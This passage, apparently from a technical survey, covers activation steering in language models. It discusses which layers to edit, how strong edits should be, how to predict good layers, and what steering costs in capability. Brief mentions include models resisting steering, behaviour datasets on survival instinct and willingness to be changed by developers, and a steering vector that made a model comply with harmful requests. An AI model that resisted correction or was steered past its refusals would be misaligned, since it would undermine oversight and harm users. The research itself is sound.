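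LION is an exception to this pattern because its summaries were better when only the prompt was edited. It won 71% of comparisons before any edit, compared with 44% for GPT-J, so repeating the edit may have worsened summaries that needed little correction. Applying one trained vector under both schedules, at several strengths, would separate the effect of which tokens are edited from the effect of training.

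## Which layers work best, and why are they often in the middle?

In most published tests, edits have the largest effect when made between about a third and half of the way through the layers. The usual explanation is that the model has not yet formed the concept being edited in earlier layers, and that little computation remains after later layers to act on the change. The best layer varies between models and behaviours, and part of the pattern may come from how researchers measure it.

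### Layer sweeps

A layer sweep repeats an edit at one layer after another and compares the effects. At each layer, the researcher computes a steering vector, adds it at strengths of 1 and −1, and records the probability of the target answer. If the probability is 0.80 at a strength of 1 and 0.45 at −1, the effect at that layer is the difference, 0.35.

In 2023, Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer of two Llama 2 Chat models. The effect on all seven behaviours peaked at similar depths, around layer 13 in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) repeated the test on Llama 3 and found the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model and layer 29 of the 70B model.

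*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) covers the same seven behaviours in four models. It first scans every layer at strengths of 1 and −1. It then tries nine strengths from −2 to 2 at each of the nine layers around the best one, and picks the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions. Across 109 of the selected edits, the average gain in probability was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new test questions.

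The table also shows results from Gilg and colleagues, who tested their preference vector at 20 layers of Gemma-3-27B. Depth is the layer number divided by the total number of layers.

| Model | Layers | Best layer | Depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 13 | 41% | Panickssery and colleagues |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 40 | 14–15 | 35–38% | Panickssery and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32 | 15 | 47% | *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* |
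| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 80 | 29 | 36% | *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 11–13 | 34–41% | Raj |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | 12–16 | 38–50% | Raj |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 32 | 13–15 | 41–47% | Raj |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 17–19 | 61–68% | Raj |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 23 (strong from 17 to 26) | 37% (27–42%) | Gilg and colleagues |

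Qwen2.5 is the only model here whose best layers lie past the halfway point. The agreement among the others is weaker evidence than it seems, because six of the nine rows are for Llama models and every row except Gemma's uses the same method, Contrastive Activation Addition. The best layer also varies slightly with the behaviour within a model. In Llama 2, Raj's procedure selected layer 11 for survival instinct, 12 for sycophancy and 13 for the other five behaviours.

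### The same strength means different things at different depths

Hidden states usually get longer as they pass through a model, because each layer adds to them. Adding a vector of fixed length therefore changes them proportionally less at later layers. Steering vectors computed at later layers also tend to be longer, which offsets some of this effect but not necessarily all of it. Panickssery and colleagues used the same steering strength at every layer and warned that this could skew their estimate of the best layer.

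The fairer comparison uses the length of the edit as a fraction of the length of the state it changes. Raj defines this as

relative strength = |α| × (length of the steering vector) / (average length of the hidden states).

Suppose the steering vector at an early layer has a length of 2 and the hidden states there have an average length of 10. With α = 1, the relative strength is 0.2. At a later layer, the lengths are 5 and 50, so the same α gives a relative strength of 0.1. A sweep at α = 1 would favour the early layer even if both layers were equally responsive to the same relative strength.

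Two experiments suggest that the peak in the middle is not just a product of this mismatch. Gilg and colleagues set the strength at each layer to 5% of the average length of that layer's hidden states. The effect still rose sharply from layer 17, peaked at 23 and collapsed above 35. Raj fixed the relative strength at 0.20 and measured how much steering one behaviour changed the model's answers on another, at seven depths from 25% to 75%. The average change in probability was about 0.036 near a depth of 42% and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six. These were side effects rather than the intended effect, but they too were greatest a little before the middle. Raj's best layers in the table lack this control because the first stage of the sweep used the same α at every layer.

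Equal relative strength isn't a perfect standard either, because one layer may need a stronger edit than another to reach its best result. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, therefore searched over layers and strengths together. The best layer differed between concepts and depended on the strength. Some concepts had a broad optimum where many nearby settings worked, while others had a narrow peak, and a small change in either setting sharply reduced the score. A study that edits every concept at one fixed layer can therefore make a concept look impossible to steer when the layer is simply wrong for it. (The next section covers ways to choose a layer without a full search.)

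### Exceptions to the middle

Larger departures from the middle appear in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026). To explain why steering vectors backfire on some inputs, the paper examines how sensitive the model is to small changes in the vector.

For each task they chose a target token that signals the desired behaviour when it comes first in a reply, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The loss is −log P(target token), which falls as that token becomes more likely. They then estimated how sharply the loss curves as the steering vector v moves in different directions. This curvature is given by the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to v, which they call the steering Hessian. If the curvature along some direction is λ, moving v a distance δ along it changes the loss by ½λδ², in addition to any change due to the slope. For δ =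 0.1, this term is 0.5 when λ is 100 and 0.005 when λ is 1.

Sharp directions have high curvature, and flat directions have low curvature. Azizi and colleagues argue that later layers greatly amplify a push along a sharp direction, by amounts that vary erratically from prompt to prompt, so the same edit can help on one prompt and hurt on another. A push along a flat direction has a smaller but steadier effect.

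The sharp part of an ordinary steering vector typically makes up 1% to 5% of its squared length. If v = (1, 0.2) and the second entry is the sharp part, its share is 0.04/1.04, or about 4%, and removing it leaves (1, 0). Removing the sharp part improved on the ordinary vector in all 25 free-text comparisons. For example, unedited Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of harmful requests. An ordinary vector meant to increase refusal lowered the rate to 36–44%, depending on the layer, while the vector without its sharp part raised it to 88–98%.

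The evidence that sharp directions reverse behaviour is weaker. Steering along the sharp part alone left the target token less likely than its opposite on 53% to 100% of inputs. But vectors built from random directions did the same on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions, so the sharp part was not always worse than random directions.

The researchers compared layers using the flat part of each steering vector, rescaled to the vector's original length. The table shows the best layer for each task and model, with the layer's depth in brackets.

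| Task | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Mistral-7B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 21 (75%) | 16 (50%) | 15 (47%) |
| Correcting the user (against sycophancy) | 14 (50%) | 14 (44%) | 19 (59%) |
| Respectful replies (against toxicity) | 10 (36%) | 20 (63%) | 21 (66%) |
| Refusing harmful requests | 20 (71%) | 10 (31%) | 8 (25%) |

Edits targeting refusal worked best a quarter of the way through Mistral and almost three quarters of the way through Qwen. In Qwen, layer 10 was best for respectful replies and layer 21 for positive sentiment. A developer who always edited the middle layer could miss the best one by a quarter of the model's depth.

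The exact positions are uncertain, though, because Azizi and colleagues tested only three layers for each combination, and not always the same three. For refusal in Mistral they tried layers 8, 10 and 12, so they could not have found a best layer later than 12. For sycophancy in the same model they tried 19, 20 and 21. In eight of the twelve cases the best layer was the first or last of the three, so a layer outside the range might have done better.

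The paper also prints a percentage beside each best layer, labelled as the share of inputs on which the edit backfired. Ten of the twelve percentages equal the layer's depth, so they are probably mislabelled and can't show how well the edits worked.

Raj tested the same three models on refusal and selected layers 12–16 in Llama 3.1, 13–15 in Mistral and 17–19 in Qwen2.5. None of these ranges includes the best refusal layer in the table above. The two studies used different vectors, measures and candidate layers, so the best layer seems to depend on the whole procedure, not only on the model and the behaviour. La Cava and Tagarelli's method chose late layers, 72% to 88% of the way through, which may likewise reflect the method's selection rule.

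### Early layers may not yet represent the concept

Contrastive Activation Addition shows most clearly what is missing at the start of a model. Each pair of texts consists of the same question followed by "A" or "B", and the method records the hidden state at that letter. Before the first layer, the hidden state for "A" is the same list of numbers, e_A, whatever the question was, and likewise e_B for "B". If the target answer is A in half of the questions, then

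average for target answers = ½e_A + ½e_B = average for opposite answers,

and the steering vector is zero. It can contain information about the behaviour only after attention has brought in the question and the model has worked out what the letter means in that context.

Panickssery and colleagues saw this in Llama 2 7B. They plotted the hidden states for refusing and complying answers along the two directions in which the states varied most. The two groups overlapped at layer 9 and separated at layer 10. For the behaviours they studied, the separation appeared about a third of the way through the model, shortly before the layers where edits worked best.

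*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) offers a broader account. Its researchers deleted and swapped whole layers, and from the results they proposed that models work in four overlapping stages:

1. Combine pieces of words into words.
2. Build up features of each token that depend on its context.
3. Turn those features into candidates for the next token.
4. Sharpen the prediction by removing features that are no longer needed.

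In the second stage, the model makes little progress towards predicting the next token, but probes become much more accurate and replacing a hidden state has much more effect on the output. One would therefore expect an edit to a concept to work there. The stages are a hypothesis about models in general and have no fixed layer numbers, so they are consistent with the layer sweeps but don't predict which layer will work best.

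Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the first stage more precisely. They copied internal values between matched prompts to find where Llama2-7B assembles English words that its tokeniser has split, and traced the process to layer 1. There, attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces of a word to the last one, and the MLP combines it with that piece's own embedding. If they are right, the model has whole words long before layer 10, so unfinished words can't explain why steering vectors from layers 2 to 9 do worse. Those layers must lack something more abstract, such as a representation of whether an answer amounts to a refusal.

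Early layers can also contain information that predicts a model's preferences, though not along the direction that represents them later. Gilg and colleagues found that a probe at layer 2 of Gemma predicted preference scores with a correlation of about 0.6, perhaps because individual words reveal much about a task. But the direction this probe used was almost at right angles to those that probes found in later layers.

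Early layers can also respond to a vector computed at a later layer. When Panickssery and colleagues added the vector from layer 13 at other layers, it worked even better at some earlier layers than at layer 13. This makes sense because a vector added at layer 8 is still in the residual stream when the model reaches layer 13. The result suggests that ordinary early edits do badly partly because the vectors computed there are poor, and not because it is too soon to intervene. The layer 13 vector may also have worked well at earlier layers because it is large compared with the shorter hidden states there.

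### Late layers may already have used the concept

The vector from layer 13 lost most of its effect when Panickssery and colleagues added it at around layer 17 or later. They suggest that by then the model has already used the relevant information and can no longer be steered by changing it. Edits to Gemma also stopped working above layer 35.

Both models still do some computation after these points, since 14 of Llama 2's 32 layers come after layer 17 and 26 of Gemma's 62 come after layer 35 (counting from zero). But the part of the computation that turns the concept into a choice seems to have ended by then.

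Gilg and colleagues located that part by repeating their copying experiment one layer at a time. At each layer, they replaced the state of the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message, with its state from a prompt that gives the two tasks in the opposite order. This should make the model switch tasks if the token's state at that layer holds the choice and later layers still use it.

| Layer where the state was copied | How often the choice switched |
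|---|---|
| Up to 24 | almost never |
| 25–27 | increasingly often |
| 28–34 | more than half of the time |
| 35 | almost never |

Edits to the task tokens worked best from layer 17 to layer 26. Together, these results suggest that the model evaluates the tasks where they appear in the prompt, stores its choice at the end-of-turn token from about layer 25 on, and has finished reading that choice by layer 35. Changing the evaluation of a task after that would be too late to affect the choice. Gilg and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and it comes from one model making one kind of choice. Their edits to Qwen-3.5-122B had little effect at any depth tested, from 25% to 90%, so there may not always be a single layer at which an edit works.

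### The limiting case: an edit after the last layer

An edit made after the last layer can affect the output only through the final matrix, so its effect can be calculated exactly. Ignoring normalisation, adding αv to the hidden state h shifts the log-odds between tokens A and B by α(u_A − u_B)·v, where u_A and u_B are the tokens' rows in that matrix. This shift doesn't depend on h, so it is the same in every context. For instance, an edit that adds 1 to the log-odds of "delicious" over "bland" multiplies the odds by about 2.7, both in a review that praises a meal and in one that quotes an unhappy customer. The edit can't change the model's assessment of whether the food was good, because no layers remain to process it.

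On a multiple-choice test where each letter is the target answer half of the time, a fixed vector added at the last layer has a steerability of exactly zero, whatever its direction or strength. Suppose the vector adds 1 to the log-odds of A over B. The log-odds of the target answer then rise by 1 on questions where A is the target and fall by 1 where B is, so the average change is zero. An edit has to act earlier, while the model can still connect the concept to the letter that stands for it.

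Restoring the final normalisation does not make the edit work, because normalisation divides the edited log-odds by a positive number. This changes the size of the gap between two words but not which one is more likely.

An edit made after the last layer also has no effect unless it is made at the token where the model is about to write, because information moves between tokens only through attention and no attention step remains. Researchers run into a less extreme form of this problem when they edit Gemma's task tokens too late.

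A late edit can still be useful if the preference is for a particular word. For example, the neuron whose removal made Qwen3-4B pick 17 was in the thirtieth of 36 layers. In free text, a favoured word can also change what the model writes next, because the word becomes part of its input. The derivation covers only fixed vectors. RE-Control and Pref-CTRL, described in the previous section, compute a new edit for every token, so they can edit the state after the last layer and still respond to context.

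### The best layer to read may not be the best to edit

In Gemma, edits had the most effect at layer 23, nine layers before the probe was most accurate. Choosing the layer by probe accuracy would therefore have meant editing at a less effective layer. The probe's correlation with preference scores rose through the first half of the model, levelled off between layers 26 and 35, and was highest at layer 32 for the end-of-turn token. Above layer 35, edits had almost no effect, though a probe could still predict the preference well at layer 59.

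Part of the gap comes from using different tokens. The probe reads the end-of-turn token, which gathers information from the whole message, while the edit changes the task tokens before information has moved from them to later tokens. But the larger reason is that a probe can work wherever the information is present, while an edit also requires later layers to use it. Information can remain in the residual stream long after the last layer that uses it.

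*Layer by Layer* (2025) tested how well hidden states from each layer of three models summarized a text, using a standard collection of tasks such as classification. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The paper suggests this is because intermediate layers have discarded low-level noise but still hold most of the information in the text, which agrees with the idea that concepts are well formed by mid-depth. These results are sometimes taken as support for editing in the middle, but the same caution applies. The experiments only read hidden states, so they don't show that changing those states would change an answer.

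Research on editing facts had already found a similar gap between locating information and changing it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They first scrambled the subject of a sentence. In one example, scrambling "The Space Needle" lowered the probability that the model would place it in Seattle from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the probability came back. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

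Next they rewrote each fact by changing the weights of a single MLP layer with an editing method called ROME. The edits did not work better where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success. The tracing result alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

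ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, where edits often failed. Most of the variation behind the 94.7% figure therefore probably comes from the last layer, and the figure does not mean that ROME needs a carefully chosen layer. Because edits succeeded almost everywhere else, causal tracing also had little variation to predict. Tracing results matched edit success more closely when Hase and colleagues redesigned the editing task to resemble causal tracing, with the subject scrambled and the correct answer as the goal. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did.

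These edits changed weights that stored facts, so the numbers don't apply directly to edits that shift a preference by changing hidden states. A fact or preference can pass through many layers, and a model may respond to a change at several of them, including some where a probe or a tracing experiment finds little. The most reliable way to find a good layer is still to try the edit at different layers and measure the model's answers.

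## Can the right layer be predicted, and should it vary with the input?

Measurements of a model's hidden states can narrow the search for a good layer, but none has reliably replaced testing the edit itself. Varying the layer with the input helps. In the most direct test, a predictor trained to choose a layer for each input raised the steerability of an ordinary steering vector by 12% to 19% over one fixed layer. Always choosing the best layer would have raised it by 55% to 86%.

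### The cost of a sweep, and how it can mislead

Gadgil and colleagues needed 7 hours on one GPU to test all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat for a single behaviour, and 11 hours for the 40 layers of Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Choosing several layers at once is much harder, since there are 4,960 ways to choose three layers from 32. Skipping the search is also risky. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025) warn in *LayerNavigator* that a badly chosen layer can weaken the intended effect and damage the model's fluency and other abilities.

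A sweep can also exaggerate the effect of an edit. Suppose the edit has a true effect of 0.10 at all 32 layers, and each measurement has an independent error of about 0.02. The best-looking layer will score about 0.14 by luck, so the questions used to choose the layer can't give a fair estimate of how well the edit works.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models resist edits, acknowledges a version of this problem. The researchers tested edits at two layers of Gemma-2-27B and kept the layer where resistance was more common. In Llama-3.3-70B, they chose layer 33 because the results there were clearer, and they note that such choices could bias their findings. But the bias isn't always large. Raj's selected edits, described in the previous section, worked almost as well on new questions as on those used for selection.

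### The best layer for each input

Gadgil and colleagues used 13 datasets of 1,000 two-choice questions about traits such as narcissism, moral views such as utilitarianism, and willingness to let developers change the model's goals. For each dataset, they computed a vector by Contrastive Activation Addition and found the single layer with the highest average steerability. This was usually layer 11 or 13 in Llama and layer 21 or 31 in Qwen.

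Picking the best layer for each question separately raised average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. The best layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. In a typical dataset, 24 of Llama's 32 layers and 35 of Qwen's 40 were the best choice for at least one training question.

These gains are upper bounds, because the researchers chose each layer after seeing its result. Suppose an edit has slopes of 2 and −1 on two questions at layer 11, and −1 and 1.5 at layer 20. The better fixed layer is 11, with an average slope of 0.5, but picking the best layer for each question after seeing the results gives an average of 1.75. Even if the slopes at every layer were random numbers around zero, the highest of 32 would nearly always be positive.

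Gadgil and colleagues built a toy model to prove that different inputs can need steering at different layers. Each hidden state has two entries, and the model replaces negative entries with zero between its first two layers. The steering vector is (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2. The behaviour's score rises with the first entry, while the second entry lowers the score at moderate values and raises it at high ones. Both inputs below start with a score of −1.

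| State at layer 1 | After an edit at layer 1 | After an edit at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, −8) | (1, 0), score 1 | (1, 4), score −2 |
| (0, 16) | (1, 10), score −2 | (1, 20), score 4 |

Each layer helps one input and backfires on the other. The researchers picked the numbers to produce this result, so the example proves only that it can happen.

### What a trained predictor achieves

In practice, the layer has to be chosen before anyone knows the result. Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the best layer from the prompt's text, which an OpenAI embedding model first converts into 3,072 numbers. They used 400 questions per dataset for training and 500 others for testing.

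The researchers also tested prompts unlike those in training. They added a sentence affirming or denying the behaviour, such as "You subscribe to the moral philosophy of deontology", to either the system message or the user's message. The table averages these four variants under "altered". It includes the fixed vector and Learn to Steer, which uses another small network to compute a new steering vector for each input.

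| Model | Vector | Prompts | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer | Inputs with a positive slope, fixed | Inputs with a positive slope, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed | Usual | 1.26 | 1.50 | 75% | 85% |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed | Altered | 1.27 | 1.64 | 74% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B | Learn to Steer | Usual | 2.10 | 2.36 | 90% | 92% |
| Llama-2-7B | Learn to Steer | Altered | 2.29 | 2.62 | 93% | 95% |
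| Qwen-1.5-14B | Fixed | Usual | 1.49 | 1.68 | 83% | 85% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | Fixed | Altered | 1.20 | 1.44 | 73% | 77% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | Learn to Steer | Usual | 1.89 | 2.07 | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | Learn to Steer | Altered | 1.50 | 1.76 | 81% | 83% |

The predictor improved the average in every case. With the fixed vector and usual prompts, it achieved roughly a third of the gain from choosing the layer in hindsight in Llama, and a seventh in Qwen. The altered prompts are a mild test because they keep the same behaviours and question format.

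Changing the vector for each input helped more than changing the layer, and doing both worked best. In both models, Learn to Steer at a fixed layer had higher steerability than the fixed vector at predicted layers.

The predictor doesn't need to pick the best layer every time. It did so only 40% to 45% of the time on two other datasets, about truthfulness and safety. But on the multiple-choice questions, the second- and third-best layers for each input also outperformed the fixed layer on average, while the fourth-best did not.

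The results were less consistent on those two datasets, which contain full written answers. For example, on truthfulness in Qwen, Learn to Steer did slightly worse with predicted layers (2.58 against 2.72), though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The test compares the probabilities of two answers that the dataset supplies, so it doesn't measure what the model would write on its own.

In Qwen3-32B, predicted layers helped the fixed vector far more. On multiple-choice questions, the vector's steerability rose from 0.23 to 0.99, and the share of inputs with a positive slope rose from 52% to 78%. The predictor saves no search time, because training it requires the same sweep that would identify the best fixed layer. Once trained, it adds less than half a second to each answer.

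### Alignment at the end of the prompt

A cheaper approach is to look for layers where the contrasting texts agree on a direction. Robertson and colleagues wrote definitions of 20 concepts and had GPT-5 generate five pairs of opposing instructions and 100 questions for each. They then combined every pair with every question. At every layer, this gave 500 difference vectors d, measured at the last token of the prompt. Their score, called prompt-boundary alignment, is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of these vectors:

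alignment = average of (dᵢ·dⱼ) / (|dᵢ||dⱼ|).

Suppose three differences at one layer are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Their pairwise similarities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, so the alignment, which is the mean of these, is 0.79. At another layer, the differences (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8) have an alignment of 0.07, so the first layer is the more promising place to edit.

The score shortens the search but doesn't replace it. Robertson and colleagues gave an automatic optimiser 50 attempts to find a good combination of layer and strength, with a language model judging the results. The optimiser took an average of 13.7 attempts to come within 5% of its eventual best result when it searched all layers, and 8.2 when it searched only the 15 layers with the highest alignment. Narrowing the search changed the best result by an average of only 0.16 points out of 100, so the resulting edits were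 about as good.

The restriction noticeably hurt 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case. In most of these 8, alignment varied across layers differently at the end of the prompt than during the response. A researcher can check for this mismatch before the search and consider more layers if necessary.

Robertson and colleagues also examined whether the differences disagree because the instructions vary or because the questions do. Their measure, concept granularity, is

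granularity = alignment between differences for the same question / overall alignment.

If the same-question alignment is 0.8 and the overall alignment is 0.4, granularity is 2. Different instructions then give similar directions for the same question, but the direction changes from one question to the next. Concepts with higher granularity took more attempts to optimise (r = 0.44) and had lower best scores (r = −0.46). These correlations are moderate, but they are consistent with the success of Learn to Steer. Some concepts need a direction that varies with the input, and a single averaged vector won't fully work for them at any layer.

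### Separation or spread?

Sun and colleagues designed their method to choose several layers without trying any edits. In the notation of Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, it scores each layer by

S = D + C, with D = B / (B + W).

B is the variation between the averages of the positive and negative texts along the steering vector, and W is the variation within the two groups. D is therefore high when the groups are well separated. C is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. To edit three layers, a researcher picks the three with the highest scores.

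Nguyen and colleagues propose almost the opposite of D. They first rescale each entry of the hidden states so that layers are comparable, then treat the difference vectors as points in space. A layer's score is the length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight lines that connects all the points:

score = sum of the lengths of the lines in the tree.

For the points (1, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 2), the tree has two lines of length 2, so the score is 4. Moving all the points by the same amount doesn't change the score, but doubling the distances between them doubles it. Doubling the variation within the groups would also raise W from, say, 1 to 4. With B = 4, D would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, so the tree score and D can rank the same layers in opposite orders.

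The researchers compared these methods on six personality traits and five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They computed vectors from about 700 pairs of texts and tested them on 100 other questions. The table gives the probability of the target answer, averaged over the models and traits. Without an edit, this average was 75.3%.

| How the layers were chosen | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
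|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 76.6% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| Separation only (D) | 76.5% | 77.9% | 77.0% |
| LayerNavigator (D + C) | 77.7% | 79.9% | 78.9% |
| Tree length | 78.0% | 79.3% | 79.4% |
| Tree length, with every difference rescaled to length 1 | 79.2% | 83.1% | 82.2% |

The tree score as defined did no better than LayerNavigator overall, winning seven of the 15 comparisons, losing seven and tying one. The version with rescaled differences won ten and lost four. Most of its average lead came from Qwen2.5-3B. On the other four models, it led by an average of only 0.1 to 0.7 points.

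The largest gain was for conscientiousness in Qwen2.5-3B, where LayerNavigator chose layers 21–23 and reached 52%, while the rescaled tree score chose layers 33–35, at the end of the 36-layer model, and reached 85%. A fixed vector added so close to the output probably can't do much to change how the model interprets the question, but it might have raised the score by correcting a bias towards "Yes" or "No". For example, suppose the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" are 6 when "Yes" is the target and 2 when "No" is. The average probability of the target is then 56%. Subtracting 4 from both log-odds raises it to 88%, although the average log-odds for the target stays at 2. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but reporting log-odds alongside probabilities would help to test it.

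The rescaled version is also hard to reconcile with prompt-boundary alignment. Vectors of length 1 are farther apart when their cosine similarity is lower, so the tree tends to be longest where the difference vectors point in less similar directions. Yet Robertson and colleagues found the best edits where those directions are more similar. Both findings could hold because Nguyen and colleagues compare prompts that end in opposite answers, while Robertson and colleagues compare opposite instructions before the model starts to answer.

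The evidence on separation also conflicts. Choosing layers by D alone did no better than chance on average, but *Predictable Steering* (Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues) reports that a related measure of separation reliably identifies the best layer. None of these scores can be trusted to pick a layer on its own until someone compares them on the same vectors and tasks.

### Choosing individual attention heads

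An edit can also target a few attention heads instead of a whole layer. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, choosing heads by the effect of zeroing them beat all three random selections in all four cases. Choosing them by probe accuracy came first only on ConFiQA with Llama-3-8B.

The random selections also varied widely, scoring 61%, 68% and 75% on ConFiQA with Qwen2.5-14B. With only one random control, the same method could therefore have looked excellent or mediocre.

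Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing a head's output with its average output on examples of the preferred behaviour. This should better predict the effect of an edit, since it adds something instead of removing it, but the results were less consistent. On ConFiQA with Qwen2.5-14B, the heads chosen this way scored 72.8%, below the best random selection.

To limit the number of tests, the researchers first tested whole attention layers, kept up to eight, and then tested every head in those layers. They ranked the heads by the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for their average effect. A head with an average effect of 0.3 and an interval from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore ranks above one with an average of 0.5 and an interval from 0.1 to 0.9.

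The search still takes a lot of compute. Testing 224 heads of Qwen2-7B on 300 inputs takes 67,200 runs, more than it would take to try an edit at each of the 28 layers with each of seven strengths on the same inputs. The search also tests heads one at a time, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the effect of changing several heads together need not equal the sum of their individual effects.

### One layer or several?

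Editing more layers can strengthen the effect, but much of the apparent benefit may come from making a larger total edit. When Gadgil and colleagues added the fixed vector at the two layers their predictor ranked highest, steerability on multiple-choice questions rose from 1.50 to 1.75 in Llama and from 1.68 to 2.09 in Qwen. Adding a third layer lowered steerability slightly in both models.

Editing two layers at strength α should be compared with editing one layer at 2α, because doubling the strength at one layer doubles the shift as long as the log-odds change linearly. By that standard, the second layer added little, only 0.25 to Llama's slope of 1.50.

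Steering vectors from nearby layers overlap because the residual stream carries early differences forward. Suppose the vector is (1, 0) at layer 11 and (1.5, 0.5) at layer 13. The layer 13 vector already contains the layer 11 difference, so adding both vectors includes that difference twice and gives a total of at least (2.5, 0.5) by layer 13. Later layers may then respond less to the repeated difference, or the edit may overshoot.

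With Learn to Steer, steering two layers instead of one roughly halved steerability on multiple-choice questions, from 2.36 to 1.19 in Llama and from 2.07 to 1.15 in Qwen. But on the datasets with full written answers, steering two or three layers gave higher slopes than steering one. In Qwen, for example, the slope for safety rose from 6.4 with one layer to 9.7 with three. These slopes are computed from log-probabilities summed over whole answers, so they are not on the same scale as the multiple-choice results.

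Nguyen and colleagues tested a possible fix for the overlap, which is to recompute the vectors after each edit. They edited one layer, measured the edited model again, and then chose the next layer and its vector. The average results for LayerNavigator and both tree scores stayed within a point of those from editing all the layers at once.

*Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes choosing several layers for each input. In a comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, this method reached an average target probability of 81.3%, against 78.9% for the tree score as defined. It took about twice as long (15.9 minutes against 8.4) and made the text slightly less fluent by one automatic measure. The rescaled tree score averages 81.5% on the same tests, so choosing layers for each input has no clear advantage on them.

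### A procedure the evidence supports

For a new model and preference, the results favour a short search over a fixed rule:

1. Divide the preference data into three parts, to compute the vector, to choose its layer and strength, and to test the final edit once. Set aside a separate collection of ordinary tasks, such as maths and general-knowledge questions, and divide it between selection and testing too.
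2. Rank the layers by prompt-boundary alignment and keep about 15. Add a few layers spread across the rest of the model, in case the ranking is wrong.
3. Try each layer at several strengths, measured relative to the length of its hidden states. Record the average log-odds, the share of inputs on which the edit backfires, and the quality of free text. Compare the results with those of several random vectors of the same length.
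4. Set the largest acceptable loss on ordinary tasks before looking at the results. Among the settings within that limit, choose the one with the best effect on the preference.
5. Add a second layer, or a predictor that varies the layer, only if it beats the best single layer at the same loss on ordinary tasks. Matching the loss prevents a larger total edit from passing for a better method.
6. Run the chosen edit once on the unused preference questions and ordinary tasks.

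The final capability check needs enough questions to detect the loss that matters. On 1,000 questions with accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a one-point drop could easily be chance. Comparing the edited and unedited models question by question reduces this error, because most of their answers will be the same. A judge's rating of fluency can't replace the check, because a model can write fluently and still make arithmetic errors. Gadgil and colleagues found no substantial change in fluency, repetition or coherence at a strength of 1, but this doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy.

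## What does a stronger edit cost in general capability?

A small edit usually reduces a model's general capability only a little. Stronger edits do more harm, and beyond some point they make the text worse without making the preference any stronger. Edits can also change other behaviours unintentionally, even at strengths that barely change scores on reasoning tests.

### Three kinds of cost

The most visible harm from a stronger edit is text that stops making sense or stops doing what the user asked. Xu and colleagues give "food food wonderful??? service 19% ##" as an example of an incoherent restaurant review. If the model instead wrote a program for collecting restaurant data, the output would be coherent but would fail the request just as badly.

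Lower accuracy on unrelated tasks is harder to notice. For example, zeroing the neuron that influenced Qwen3-4B's choice of number also shifted the probability of the right answer on a few arithmetic problems.

An edit can also change behaviours other than its target. For example, the vector that controlled which of two tasks Gemma picked also made it comply with many harmful requests.

Each of these side effects can occur without the others, so each needs its own test. For example, an edit that makes a model praise every restaurant may make it worse at division without affecting its English, or make it flatter users without affecting its ability to solve maths problems.

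### Preference and competence at different strengths

Xu and colleagues measured the first kind of cost alongside the preference itself. As described earlier, they treat the probability of a prepared answer as task competence multiplied by preference. The two preference probabilities add up to 1, so adding the two answers gives competence alone:

P(competent answer) = P(praise) + P(complaint).

They convert this to log-odds too, by taking the logarithm of P(competent answer) divided by 1 − P(competent answer).

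Suppose an unedited model gives the praise a probability of 0.45 and the complaint 0.15. Its preference log-odds is log(0.45/0.15) = 1.10, and its competence is 0.60. A strong edit changes the probabilities to 0.30 and 0.02, which raises the preference log-odds to 2.71 but lowers competence to 0.32. The model now favours the praise over the complaint more strongly, although it is less likely to produce that praise than before.

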